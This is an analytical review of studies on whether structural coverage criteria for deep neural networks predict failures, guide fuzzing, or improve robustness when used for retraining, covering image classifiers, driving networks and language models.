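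Testing the majority claim would require sampling value combinations instead of images. For a small ReLU network, a solver could check a complete on/off state exactly. The network is linear over the inputs that produce a given state, so linear inequalities can describe those inputs, the permitted distance from a seed image and the condition that the network prefers a particular label. For ten digits, ten linear programs would determine whether the state can occur in an altered copy of the seed that receives the correct label, and in one that receives each of the nine wrong labels. At half a second per program, roughly the speed that Sun and colleagues achieved on their MNIST classifiers, checking 1,000 states against 100 seeds would take about six days.

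These programs would show whether a cell contains both kinds of altered copy, but not which kind is more common. To estimate that, the researcher could take a random walk inside the cell, within the permitted distance of the seed, and record the network's label at many points. The walk could start from the solver's solution if it ran long enough that the starting point no longer affected the estimate. The same method could work for pair configurations, which are few enough to check one by one in a layer of 64 neurons, although each pair configuration's cell is a union of many smaller ones.

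The results would have to separate three kinds of combination: those that are impossible, those produced only by images far from any seed, and those within reach of a seed. If most of the sampled points in most of the possible cells were adversarial, the majority claim would hold for that network, criterion and distance. If nearly every cell within reach of a seed contained a few adversarial examples among many harmless copies, a passing test would be weak evidence about the other inputs in its cell, which is what Li and colleagues' argument from broken homogeneity requires.

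## Do test sets with higher coverage contain more failures?

Among test sets of equal size that contain only natural inputs, those with higher structural coverage contain only slightly more failures, if any. To measure this, researchers draw many random test sets, record each set's coverage and failures, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if coverage and failures rank the sets in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. When the sets also contain adversarial examples, the correlation is stronger for some criteria but negative for others.

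### Why set size and shared causes matter

Comparing test sets of different sizes would make almost any coverage criterion look useful. Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied an MNIST classifier that misclassified 1,215 of the 10,000 test images. A random set of 100 images would contain about 12 failures, and a random set of 1,000 would contain about 122. The larger set would almost always have higher coverage too, even if coverage were unrelated to which images the network misclassifies. Test set size also matters when evaluating coverage for ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that coverage of Java programs had only a low to moderate correlation with the tests' effectiveness once they controlled for the number of tests.

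Even when test sets are the same size, fifty images that fail because of one fault add fifty to a count of wrong outputs. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of misclassified inputs and either coverage or image diversity. They suspected that redundant failures had obscured a relationship, so they estimated the number of distinct faults instead.

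### Grouping misclassified images into faults

An ordinary program has faulty lines that a programmer can point to, but a network does not. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore treat a cluster of similar misclassified images as one fault. They find the clusters as follows:

1. Run the network on the training and test images and collect all those it misclassifies.
2. Describe each image by 512 features taken from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and add the true class and the predicted class.
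3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Use the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN to find dense groups, and discard images that belong to none.

They applied the procedure to six combinations of network and dataset, covering handwritten digits, house numbers, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs. It produced between 85 and 187 clusters per network.

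To check whether the failures in a cluster share a cause, they retrained the network on the original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each of two CIFAR-10 networks. Before retraining, the networks had misclassified all the images in the clusters. After retraining, the first network correctly classified an average of 66.6% of the held-out images, but only 27.7% of the images in other clusters. For the second network, the figures were 69.0% and 29.8%.

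The gap of about 39 percentage points supports the idea that images in a cluster fail for related reasons. But the experiment had no control that retrained the network without adding misclassified images. Retraining alone can change which difficult images a network gets wrong, so some of the improvement on both groups may not come from repairing a fault. The check also covers only large clusters. The first network had 187 clusters averaging about 15 images, and 15% of a cluster that size is only two or three images.

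### Faults compared with diversity and coverage

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with *geometric diversity*, which measures how much the images in a set differ. Let $V$ be a matrix with one row per image, containing its VGG-16 features. The diversity of the set is

$$G=\det(VV^{\mathsf T})$$

The score is the squared volume of the box-like shape that the rows span. For two images whose feature vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, it equals $\sin^2\theta$. It is 1 if the vectors are at right angles, 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart, and 0 if they are identical. A tester can calculate it without the labels or the network under test.

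The researchers first checked that the geometric diversity score rises as a test set becomes more varied. They took sets of 100 images from a single class and gradually replaced images until all ten classes were present, and the score rose with each added class. They dropped a measure based on file compression because it failed this check and took about an hour to compute for one set.

For the main experiment, they drew 60 random sets of natural images at each of five sizes: 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000. At each size, they correlated the number of faults in a set with its diversity and with several coverage scores. The following table gives the average coefficient over the five sizes for four of the networks.

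| Measure | 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5, MNIST | LeNet-1, MNIST | LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Multisection coverage | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Neuron coverage | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Geometric diversity correlated fairly consistently with faults, with individual coefficients between 0.25 and 0.39, but the correlation between coverage and faults was erratic. On LeNet-1, the coefficient for boundary coverage was −0.30 for sets of 100 images, 0.32 for sets of 200 and −0.13 for sets of 1,000. With only 60 sets, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.25 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and chance can easily produce swings like these.

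The data from Aghababaeyan and colleagues fit a weak correlation between coverage and faults at least as well as they fit the paper's conclusion that there is none. All 16 average correlations for coverage in the table are positive. If the sets of different sizes are independent samples, each average has a margin of error of about 0.11, and the average for top-k neuron coverage exceeds that margin on three of the four networks. The 16 averages are not separate pieces of evidence, because the criteria within a column share test sets, but results this one-sided would be rare if every true correlation were zero.

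Even the best of these measures would give a tester limited help. A rank correlation of 0.3 means that, ignoring ties, the more diverse of two random sets has more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Top-k coverage has an average correlation of 0.17 over the four networks, which corresponds to about 56%.

The comparison may also favour geometric diversity, because the researchers used VGG-16 features both to define the faults and to calculate diversity, whereas coverage depends on the neurons of the network under test. They also checked whether varied sets might reach more fault clusters simply because they reach more clusters of any kind. They clustered all the test images of two datasets, including the correctly classified ones, and counted how many clusters each set reached. This count had no significant positive correlation with faults (coefficients from −0.27 to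 0.17). That explanation is therefore unlikely, but geometric diversity might still correlate less with faults defined from a different set of features.

It is also unclear why diversity would correlate with faults but not with misclassified images in small sets. If LeNet-5's failures were spread evenly over its 85 clusters, a set of 100 images would contain about 12 failures from about 11 clusters, so the two counts would be almost the same. The counts can differ much only if a few clusters are very large. If none are, the contrast with the preliminary experiments may be partly due to chance. For 1,000 images, the same calculation gives roughly 120 failures from about 64 clusters, so the two counts would differ widely.

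The MNIST classifiers in this study were unusually inaccurate. LeNet-5 classified 87.9% of the test images correctly and LeNet-1 classified 84.5%, whereas other researchers' LeNet-5 networks were about 98.7% accurate. Frequent failures make a correlation between coverage and failures easier to detect, but a poorly trained classifier may have different faults from a good one.

### Test sets that contain adversarial examples

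Chen and colleagues ran a larger study in 2020, using nine combinations of network and dataset. Six were image classifiers, two predicted steering from road images, and one recognised spoken commands. For each network and each attack, they drew 500 test sets of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs) that mixed natural inputs with adversarial examples. They also drew 500 sets of each size with natural inputs only. The work took more than six months of computing.

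They measured effectiveness in two ways, by the share of adversarial examples in a set and by the share of inputs that the network got wrong. The two shares are almost the same in the mixed sets, because most of the wrong outputs come from the adversarial examples. Set size made little difference, so the results below are for sets of 1,000.

For each criterion, the nine networks and their attacks gave 29 correlations between coverage and the share of adversarial examples. For multisection coverage, 13 were significantly negative, nine were not significant, six were weakly positive, and only one reached 0.4, the level that Chen and colleagues call moderate. Strong neuron activation coverage did best, with five correlations of at least 0.4, nine weaker positive correlations, 12 that were not significant, and three that were negative.

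A few of the correlations with the share of wrong outputs show how much depends on the attack and the criterion:

| Network and data | Criterion | Sets with FGSM | Sets with CW | Natural inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Multisection | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | Strong activation | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Multisection | −0.34 | −0.49 | 0.03 |
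| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Strong activation | 0.73 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Multisection | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Strong activation | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On ResNet-20, strong activation coverage is a good guide to FGSM examples but a poor one to CW examples. For both attacks, sets with more failures tend to have lower multisection coverage. Chen and colleagues attribute this to natural inputs and adversarial examples occupying the same regions, so natural inputs raise coverage just as much, and sometimes more. The two criteria differed most on the driving networks. When the researchers blocked out random parts of the road images for one network, the share of altered images had a correlation of 0.81 with strong activation coverage and −0.99 with multisection coverage, so the two criteria would have ranked the same 500 sets in nearly opposite orders. The blocked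 areas may make images more alike, so that together they reach fewer sections, while also pushing some neurons past their training maximum.

The same study includes a small test of sign-sign coverage, the criterion based on sign changes in adjacent layers. Chen and colleagues drew 200 sets of 1,000 inputs for VGG-16, a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, with CW as the attack. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial examples was −0.54, far too strong to be due to chance. On the same network and attack, the five simpler criteria had correlations between −0.18 and 0.12, so the more elaborate criterion was a worse guide in this case. The test covered only one network and one attack, and it did not include natural failures.

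With FGSM on LeNet-5, the correlations for multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage were all positive (0.14, 0.29 and 0.56), which agrees with the rise Usman and colleagues measured for these criteria on MNIST. But the results on ResNet-20 and VGG-19 show that the pattern does not hold for every network. A tester with only the MNIST results would probably overestimate how well coverage detects attacks.

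These results also show that, when adversarial examples are present, coverage correlates with failures only for some criteria with some attacks, though later papers repeat the claim without that qualification. Li and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples explained the early evidence for coverage, and the results for strong activation coverage with FGSM show how they could have. The results for multisection coverage on ResNet-20 show the opposite correlation.

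*Revisiting deep neural network test coverage from the test effectiveness perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of Chen and colleagues' study, has a more positive emphasis. It uses three measures of effectiveness instead of two and includes newer coverage metrics. Yan and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies, which they describe as uniformly negative, and report that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other. Non-structural coverage here means scores based on how much the network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data. In the 2020 version, one such score correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial examples on five of the nine networks.

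Two measures can complement each other even if neither predicts failures well by itself. Suppose that two scores each have a correlation of 0.2 with failures and are uncorrelated with each other. Their best combination would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}$, or about 0.28, with failures, so a tester would benefit from using both. Structural coverage could therefore have some use alongside other measures even if the earlier negative results hold.

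A coverage score might also indicate how comprehensive a test set is without indicating how many failures it contains. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) reports that some common metrics track comprehensiveness but are not robust enough in an invariability analysis, which checks whether a score stays the same when it should. This supports using coverage to notice that a test set is narrow more than it supports comparing two sets by small differences in their scores.

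### Coverage of language models

Almost all of this research concerns image classifiers. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and most now use the transformer architecture. In a transformer, each layer computes a new representation of every token, and a mechanism called self-attention lets each token's representation depend on the others. A neuron therefore produces one output per token, so a sentence of 20 tokens gives 20 outputs for the same neuron.

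Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, use a general definition that can accommodate this. A criterion divides a network $f$ into a set $U$ of units, which may be single neurons, groups of neurons in one layer or groups that span several layers. It then applies a rule $\varphi$ to the values that each unit produces on the test set $D$:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(f,D)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\varphi\big(f(u,D)\big)$$

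For neuron coverage, each unit is one neuron, and $\varphi$ is 1 if the neuron's largest output reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron outputs −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 for the three tokens of a short text, and the threshold is 0.5. The largest output, 0.9, reaches the threshold, so the text covers the neuron. If the tester averaged the outputs instead, the result would be 0.27 and the text would not cover the neuron.

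If coverage uses each neuron's largest output over the tokens in a text, a long text gives the neuron more chances to pass the threshold than a short one. Two test sets with the same number of texts may then differ in coverage only because one has more tokens. A fair comparison would have to fix the total number of tokens as well as the number of texts. If the model also generates text, the tester has to decide whether to count the generated tokens.

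The number of units is also larger. A single layer of 3,072 neurons, a common width in small transformers, has about 4.7 million pairs and 18.9 million on/off configurations of pairs. Ren and colleagues therefore limited their study to criteria computable in time polynomial in the model's size. They still included criteria based on single neurons, groups within a layer and groups across layers.

They tested models with three designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT turn a text into an internal representation, which another layer can use to classify the text. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA generate text one token at a time. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. Measuring neuron coverage requires access to a model's internal values, so all the models are open. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 date from 2018 and 2019, and current commercial systems are far larger, so it is uncertain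 how well the results apply to them.

In one part of the study, Ren and colleagues used the kind of control that the DeepGauge experiment lacked. They compared the coverage added by error-causing texts with the coverage added by noisy texts, and the error-causing texts added only 0.32% more. They infer that most of the coverage gained from error-causing texts comes from the fact that the inputs are new. This fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that natural inputs and adversarial examples have a similar ability to raise structural coverage.

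Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Across 33 configurations of model, task and criterion, it gave the hoped-for result in 26 for how varied the inputs were and in 30 for how well they represented the different categories. However, one of the newer criteria depends on the order in which the tests run, so its score is partly random. Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage can help assess simple diversity but does little to reveal adversarial errors.

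Aghababaeyan and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between coverage and diversity for images. The results may differ partly because of how much the test sets varied. Random sets of several hundred images from one dataset usually contain all ten classes in similar proportions, so their diversity varies little and a correlation with coverage would be hard to detect. A set missing whole categories is much easier to distinguish. If so, coverage might help a tester spot a badly unbalanced test set but not rank two reasonable ones.

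The errors in the language-model comparison are adversarial, so it bears only indirectly on the 2019 claim about natural failures. It does suggest that an earlier finding also holds for text, namely that inputs designed to cause failures don't necessarily raise coverage much more than harmless inputs do.

### How strong a correlation the natural test sets could show

Chen and colleagues' sets of natural inputs are the most direct check on the claim that coverage does not correlate with misclassified natural inputs. The 45 correlation coefficients, one for each of the five structural criteria on each of the nine networks, range from −0.17 to 0.20. With 500 sets, a coefficient above about 0.09 or below about −0.09 is statistically significant. Eight are significantly positive and two are significantly negative. Ten significant correlations are more than chance would usually produce, but all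 45 correlations are weak.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the correlations are weak because many of their networks make few natural errors. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each image adds a fixed amount to the coverage of a set, whatever else the set contains. The correlation across random sets is then the same as the correlation, across single images, between the amount an image adds and whether it fails. Let $p$ be the share of images that fail. Let $d$ be how much more coverage a failing image adds than a passing one on average, in standard deviations of the amounts within each group. The correlation is

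$$r=\frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2p(1-p)}}$$

Chen and colleagues' LeNet-5 misclassifies 1.3% of the MNIST test images. Even if failing images added one standard deviation more coverage than passing ones, the correlation would be only 0.11. The measured correlation for multisection coverage was 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.09, so the data are consistent with a difference that large. Li and colleagues' experiments on MNIST probably had the same limitation.

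VGG-19 misclassifies 35% of the ImageNet photographs, so the same difference between failing and passing images would produce a correlation of 0.43. The highest correlation measured was 0.19, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. On ResNet-50, which misclassifies 32% of the photographs, no structural criterion had a correlation above 0.09. On a CIFAR-100 classifier that gets 29% of its images wrong, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.04. These three networks are the best support for the 2019 claim because rare failures cannot explain their weak correlations, but they do not show that the correlation is exactly zero.

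The speech network is an exception. It gets about 5% of the recordings wrong, and multisection coverage had a correlation of 0.20 with its failures. By the same formula, the failing recordings added about 0.9 standard deviations more coverage than the others. This is only a rough estimate because real inputs overlap in what they cover, but it shows that a correlation that looks negligible across whole sets can occur alongside a sizeable difference between individual inputs. A tester who chose recordings for the coverage they add might find failures faster than one who chose at random. Random sets can't be used to test this, because sets of 1,000 inputs from the same source differ little in coverage, and deliberate selection could achieve much higher coverage than any of them.

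The studies on natural inputs also did not test the criteria to which Li and colleagues' argument about sparse cells applies most strongly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested criteria that treat neurons one at a time or rank them within a layer, as did Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues list DeepCT's combinations of neurons as future work, and the test sets in their sign-sign experiment included adversarial examples. The evidence for a weak or absent correlation on natural inputs therefore comes from criteria whose cells natural inputs fill comparatively well.

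## Does aiming for coverage find failures that other searches miss?

Searches that aim for coverage find many failures. But when researchers ran a search with and without a coverage objective, the objective did not help. This supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that earlier successes came from the search method. It is less clear whether coverage leads a tester to different failures, because most of these experiments counted failures without comparing them.

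### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers mostly generate failing images with gradient attacks such as FGSM or with coverage-guided fuzzing, which adapts a method from ordinary software testing. The fuzzer picks a seed image that the network classifies correctly, applies a random change such as a rotation or blur, and runs the result through the network. If the new label is wrong, the fuzzer records a failure. If the label is still right, the fuzzer adds the altered image to the pool of seeds if it raised coverage and discards it otherwise.

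To measure what coverage contributes, a researcher could run the same fuzzer twice with the same seeds, alterations and budget. One run would keep the altered images that raise coverage, and the other would keep the same number chosen at random. The budget could be a number of altered images or an amount of computing time, and the choice matters because measuring coverage takes time that an unguided search could use to try more images.

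To tell whether coverage finds failures that other searches miss, we need to compare which failures each search finds, not just how many. Suppose a search without coverage finds failures for 65 of 100 seeds, and a search with coverage finds them for 35. If the 35 seeds are among the 65, coverage has added nothing. If they are the other 35, the two searches together find a failure for every seed, and a tester would want to run both.

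### Adding a coverage term to an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, came close to this comparison with gradient attacks. They used CW and PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeats small FGSM-like steps and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original image. They added a term to each attack that is meant to raise neuron coverage. With CW, the search then looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that minimises

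$$\alpha\,L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)+\|\delta\|_\infty+\lambda\sum_{l}\mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),U\big)$$

Here $h$ is the network, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ decreases as the network's output moves towards a wrong label. The constant $\alpha$ weights $L$, and the second term keeps the largest pixel change small. The third term measures how far the outputs of layer $l$ are from $U$, a uniform distribution in which every neuron is equally active. The constant $\lambda$ weights this third term, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original attack.

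More even outputs within a layer can raise coverage. Suppose a layer's four neurons output 8, 1, 1 and 0. After the outputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, only one neuron exceeds a threshold of 0.2. If the search changes the outputs to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rescaled values are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so three neurons exceed the threshold.

The experiment covered eight networks with between 478 and 563,210 neurons: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles from road images. Each test set started with 100 images, with equal numbers from each class. The researchers produced 2,095 test sets by varying the attack, its settings, the target layer and $\lambda$. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage started at 22.8% of neurons on average, and the extra term raised it by an average of 17% of its starting value. At a threshold of 0.75, however,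 the term lowered coverage on one steering network by an average of 16%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues count an altered image as a defect if the network gets it wrong, so a test set's defect rate is simply the attack's success rate. The average success rate fell steadily as they increased the weight:

| Weight of the coverage term ($\lambda$) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
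| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

This is good evidence that the coverage term did not make the attacks more productive. It is weaker evidence that coverage itself does harm, because almost any second objective would compete with the aim of changing the label. A further control could test this by replacing the coverage term with an unrelated term of equal weight. The researchers also did not compare which images the attacks succeeded on at different weights, so we cannot tell whether the coverage term exposed failures that the original attack missed.

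The correlations between coverage and defects are less one-sided. The researchers calculated 64, one for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold. Of these, 33 were negative, 23 were positive and eight were missing. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7), both from CW attacks on the same digit classifier. The average correlation across the networks was −0.38 for CW with a threshold of zero, but between −0.08 and 0.10 for the other seven combinations of attack and threshold. Coverage was therefore mostly unrelated to defects, whereas the paper's abstract states that higher coverage leads to fewer defects.

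Each correlation pools test sets that differ in more than the weight on the coverage term. With PGD, for example, the permitted change to a pixel was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A larger limit makes an attack more likely to succeed and may also let it activate more neurons, which could hide a negative effect of the coverage term. The success rates at different weights are therefore better evidence of the term's effect than the correlations are.

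### Less natural images and a preference for certain classes

Most testers care less about a failure if it involves an image that the network would never receive. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore scored how natural their test sets looked, using two measures developed for computer-generated images. The Inception Score is high if a separate classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and finds many classes across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. The researchers left out MNIST because both measures are designed for photographs.

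Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 correlations. Several of these were strong, while only one strong correlation linked higher coverage to more natural images. Between one pair of test sets, coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 and FID rose from 0.10 to 2.96. In eight of the 32 correlations for FID, higher coverage went with better FID, although the paper claims that raising coverage "invariably" worsens it. More than half of the PGD results, across both measures, were not statistically significant.

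The formula suggests one reason why CW produces less natural images. The penalty for large pixel changes has a fixed weight of 1, so when $\lambda$ is 1,000, the search can make much larger changes if they make the outputs more even. PGD instead has a fixed limit on pixel changes, and the researchers attribute its many insignificant results to that limit.

They also asked whether the altered images led the network to favour certain classes. Let $p_k$ be the share of a test set that the network assigns to class $k$, out of $|C|$ classes. Their measure, which ecologists use for the balance of species in a habitat, is

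$$\frac{-\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log|C|}$$

The measure of prediction balance is 1 if the network predicts all classes equally often and 0 if it predicts the same class for every image. Its correlations with coverage do not support the claim that higher coverage makes predictions more biased. Only 21 of the 64 correlations were negative, 39 were positive, and the average over the networks was positive for both attacks at all four thresholds.

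A separate experiment on a digit classifier gives better evidence of bias. Images of eights tended to activate the most neurons. The researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the network then labelled 45% of the images as eights, up from 10%. A search can evidently raise coverage by making the network label many images as eights, which makes the tests less varied. However, the researchers do not report the labels after the same attack without the coverage term, so the attack itself may have caused some of the shift. They also report a balance score of 0.26 for the altered set, but a set with 45% of its predictions in one of ten classes cannot score below 0.30, so the figure must be an error or come from a different calculation.

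Part of the problem may be this way of raising coverage, so Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, a tool that alters road images to increase neuron coverage. Across the two tools, the only correlation strong enough to support any of the three supposed benefits was between coverage and balanced predictions, for DeepTest. Many images from both tools had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. Nobody could steer by a white image, so counting a wrong prediction for it as a failure makes coverage-guided testing look more successful than it is.

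One result does favour coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that, in the DeepXplore study, higher neuron coverage tended to increase the distance between generated images. These images vary more in their pixels, but that does not show whether they expose more faults, since even a white image is far from an ordinary road scene by this measure.

### Fuzzing compared with gradient attacks

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), a different group from Yan and Chen (2024), compared two established tools, DeepHunter and PGD, in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. DeepHunter is a coverage-guided fuzzer that changes brightness, contrast and blur, adds noise, and shifts, scales, shears or rotates images. The researchers used each tool to generate 1,000 images for each of eight classifiers, which were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN (house numbers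 from street photographs).

PGD fooled seven of the eight networks more often than DeepHunter did, with success rates of at least 99.8%, compared with 61.7% to 94.4% for DeepHunter. On the eighth, a CIFAR-10 classifier, DeepHunter succeeded with 94.4% of its images and PGD with 88.7%. PGD's largest pixel change was also 3 to 100 times smaller on average.

The difference in pixel change exaggerates the difference in quality. Shifting a handwritten digit slightly can turn black pixels white, the largest possible change, but a reader still sees the same digit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is a poor measure for DeepHunter's images. They also report average changes of more than 3 for DeepHunter on CIFAR-10, which is impossible on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the ratio of 100 may partly reflect different scales.

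This comparison does not isolate coverage either. PGD uses the gradient to find harmful changes and DeepHunter makes random ones, so PGD would probably succeed more often whether or not DeepHunter tracked coverage. A more informative experiment in the same paper varied only how coverage was treated. The researchers modified gradient attacks to limit the change in coverage while searching for adversarial examples. The attacks still succeeded almost every time on every network. High coverage is therefore unnecessary for finding adversarial examples, as Li and colleagues suspected, though a tester might still want coverage to find other failures.

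### Retraining and robustness

Developers can add failing images to the training data and retrain the network, much as programmers fix a bug that a test has exposed. If coverage-guided tests reveal important weaknesses, retraining on the failing images should make the network more robust, meaning small changes to an image are less likely to cause a wrong label.

Yan and colleagues tested whether retraining on examples that raise coverage makes a network more robust. In each of ten steps, they chose 250 adversarial examples that raised the training set's coverage, added them to the set and retrained the network. They then measured robustness in 11 ways. Coverage rose throughout, but none of the 11 measures improved steadily. Across all the networks, the correlations between coverage and robustness ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, and most were close to zero. The researchers did not retrain on the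 same number of adversarial examples chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing by coverage was better or worse.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) kept the original test set for each dataset and compared networks. One of their measures of robustness was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an image must change before its label does. Networks with higher neuron coverage had slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The only positive relationship was a weak one on CIFAR-10, between CLEVER scores and strong neuron activation coverage. These results are a reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of a robust network. They provide little evidence about whether a tester who raises coverage on one network will find more failures,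 because the study varied the networks and not the tests.

In a second retraining experiment, Yan and colleagues compared coverage-guided images with PGD examples. The table below shows the accuracy of three networks after retraining, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Network | Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | Coverage-guided images | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
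| LeNet-1, MNIST | PGD examples | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coverage-guided images | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.1% (+0.1) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 86.7% (−5.0) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
| SADL-1, SVHN | Coverage-guided images | 94.0% (+4.3) | 83.0% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| SADL-1, SVHN | PGD examples | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.3% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

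Retraining on coverage-guided images gave almost no protection against PGD. Retraining on PGD examples gave substantial protection against PGD but reduced accuracy on the coverage-guided images, except on the three MNIST networks. On LeNet-1, one of those three, retraining on PGD examples improved accuracy on coverage-guided images more than retraining on coverage-guided images did. On VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 network, retraining on coverage-guided images left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

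The coverage-guided images in this table were much easier to classify than those in the comparison of success rates. LeNet-1 classified about 88% of them correctly before retraining, whereas it had misclassified 92.5% of DeepHunter's images in the earlier experiment. The gains on MNIST may be only a few percentage points partly because few of the images caused errors before retraining.

The lack of transfer is the best evidence in this study that the two tools expose different weaknesses. If they exposed the same ones, training against PGD should have helped against DeepHunter's images too. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the study and extended it to a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. It confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones at both finding failures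 and improving robustness, and that training on gradient-based examples does not repair the failures that coverage-driven methods find.

The replication did not support Yan and colleagues' explanation for the lack of transfer, which was that the two methods can use different kinds of alteration. A gradient attack can only use differentiable alterations, whose effect on the network varies smoothly enough for calculus to apply, but a coverage-driven method can also use others. When the replication restricted coverage-driven methods to differentiable alterations, training on gradient-based examples still did not repair the failures.

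Coverage might explain the remaining difference, but so might the size of the changes. On the SVHN networks in the 2020 study, PGD changed pixels by up to about 0.03, while the largest pixel change in DeepHunter's images averaged about 0.7. Training a network to tolerate tiny changes doesn't necessarily prepare it for a much brighter image, even though brightness varies smoothly.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner made a more direct comparison in a 2022 study of person detection. They altered images of crowded scenes using natural transformations, corruptions such as noise, and adversarial attacks. They counted an altered image as a bug if it made the YOLOv3 detector perform much worse. In a second version, the image also had to raise coverage. Retraining on the bugs improved performance by an average of 26% to 64% in relative terms, depending on the type of alteration, but they found no evidence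 that the coverage metrics helped improve robustness. Both versions used the same kinds of alteration, so this result is more relevant to the value of coverage than any comparison of DeepHunter with PGD.

### Fuzzing results from 2026

More recent work gives a more favourable impression of coverage-guided fuzzing. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) used a modified version of DeepHunter to test networks for MNIST, SVHN, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100. They altered images with effects such as fog, rain and motion blur, which are closer than adversarial noise to what a car's camera might record. After they retrained the networks on the failures, accuracy on other fuzzed images rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.4 points.

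These gains do not show that coverage helped, because all 84 configurations in the study used a coverage criterion. The configurations combined seven criteria with three rules for choosing seeds on each of the four datasets. The fuzzer records an image as a failure only if the original network gets it wrong, so accuracy on these images started at or near zero, which left room for a large gain. A network that learns to cope with fog and blur from some of the failures will probably classify many of the others correctly, whether or not coverage guided the search. Yan and colleagues had likewise found that retraining mostly helps against the kind of alteration used to produce the training images.

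Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria for guiding a fuzzer. Three were structural (neuron coverage, multisection coverage and neuron boundary coverage), and four were non-structural and used only the network's final layer. The gains from retraining differed only modestly between criteria. Fuzzing guided by three of the non-structural criteria also reached about as much structural coverage as fuzzing guided by the structural criteria. One possible reason is that all the criteria guide the search equally well. Another is that the fuzzer's alterations themselves produce most of the coverage and failures, so the choice of criterion hardly matters. A run without guidance would help to distinguish these explanations.

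An unguided fuzzing run should also be at least as fast as one guided by the fastest criterion, because it doesn't have to compute coverage. With a limit of 15,000 iterations, fuzzing took an average of about 128 minutes with the fastest criterion, roughly 18.6 hours with neuron coverage, and nearly 52.5 hours with multisection coverage. To find as many failures per hour as the fastest criterion, neuron coverage would have to find about nine times as many per iteration, and multisection coverage about 25 times as many.

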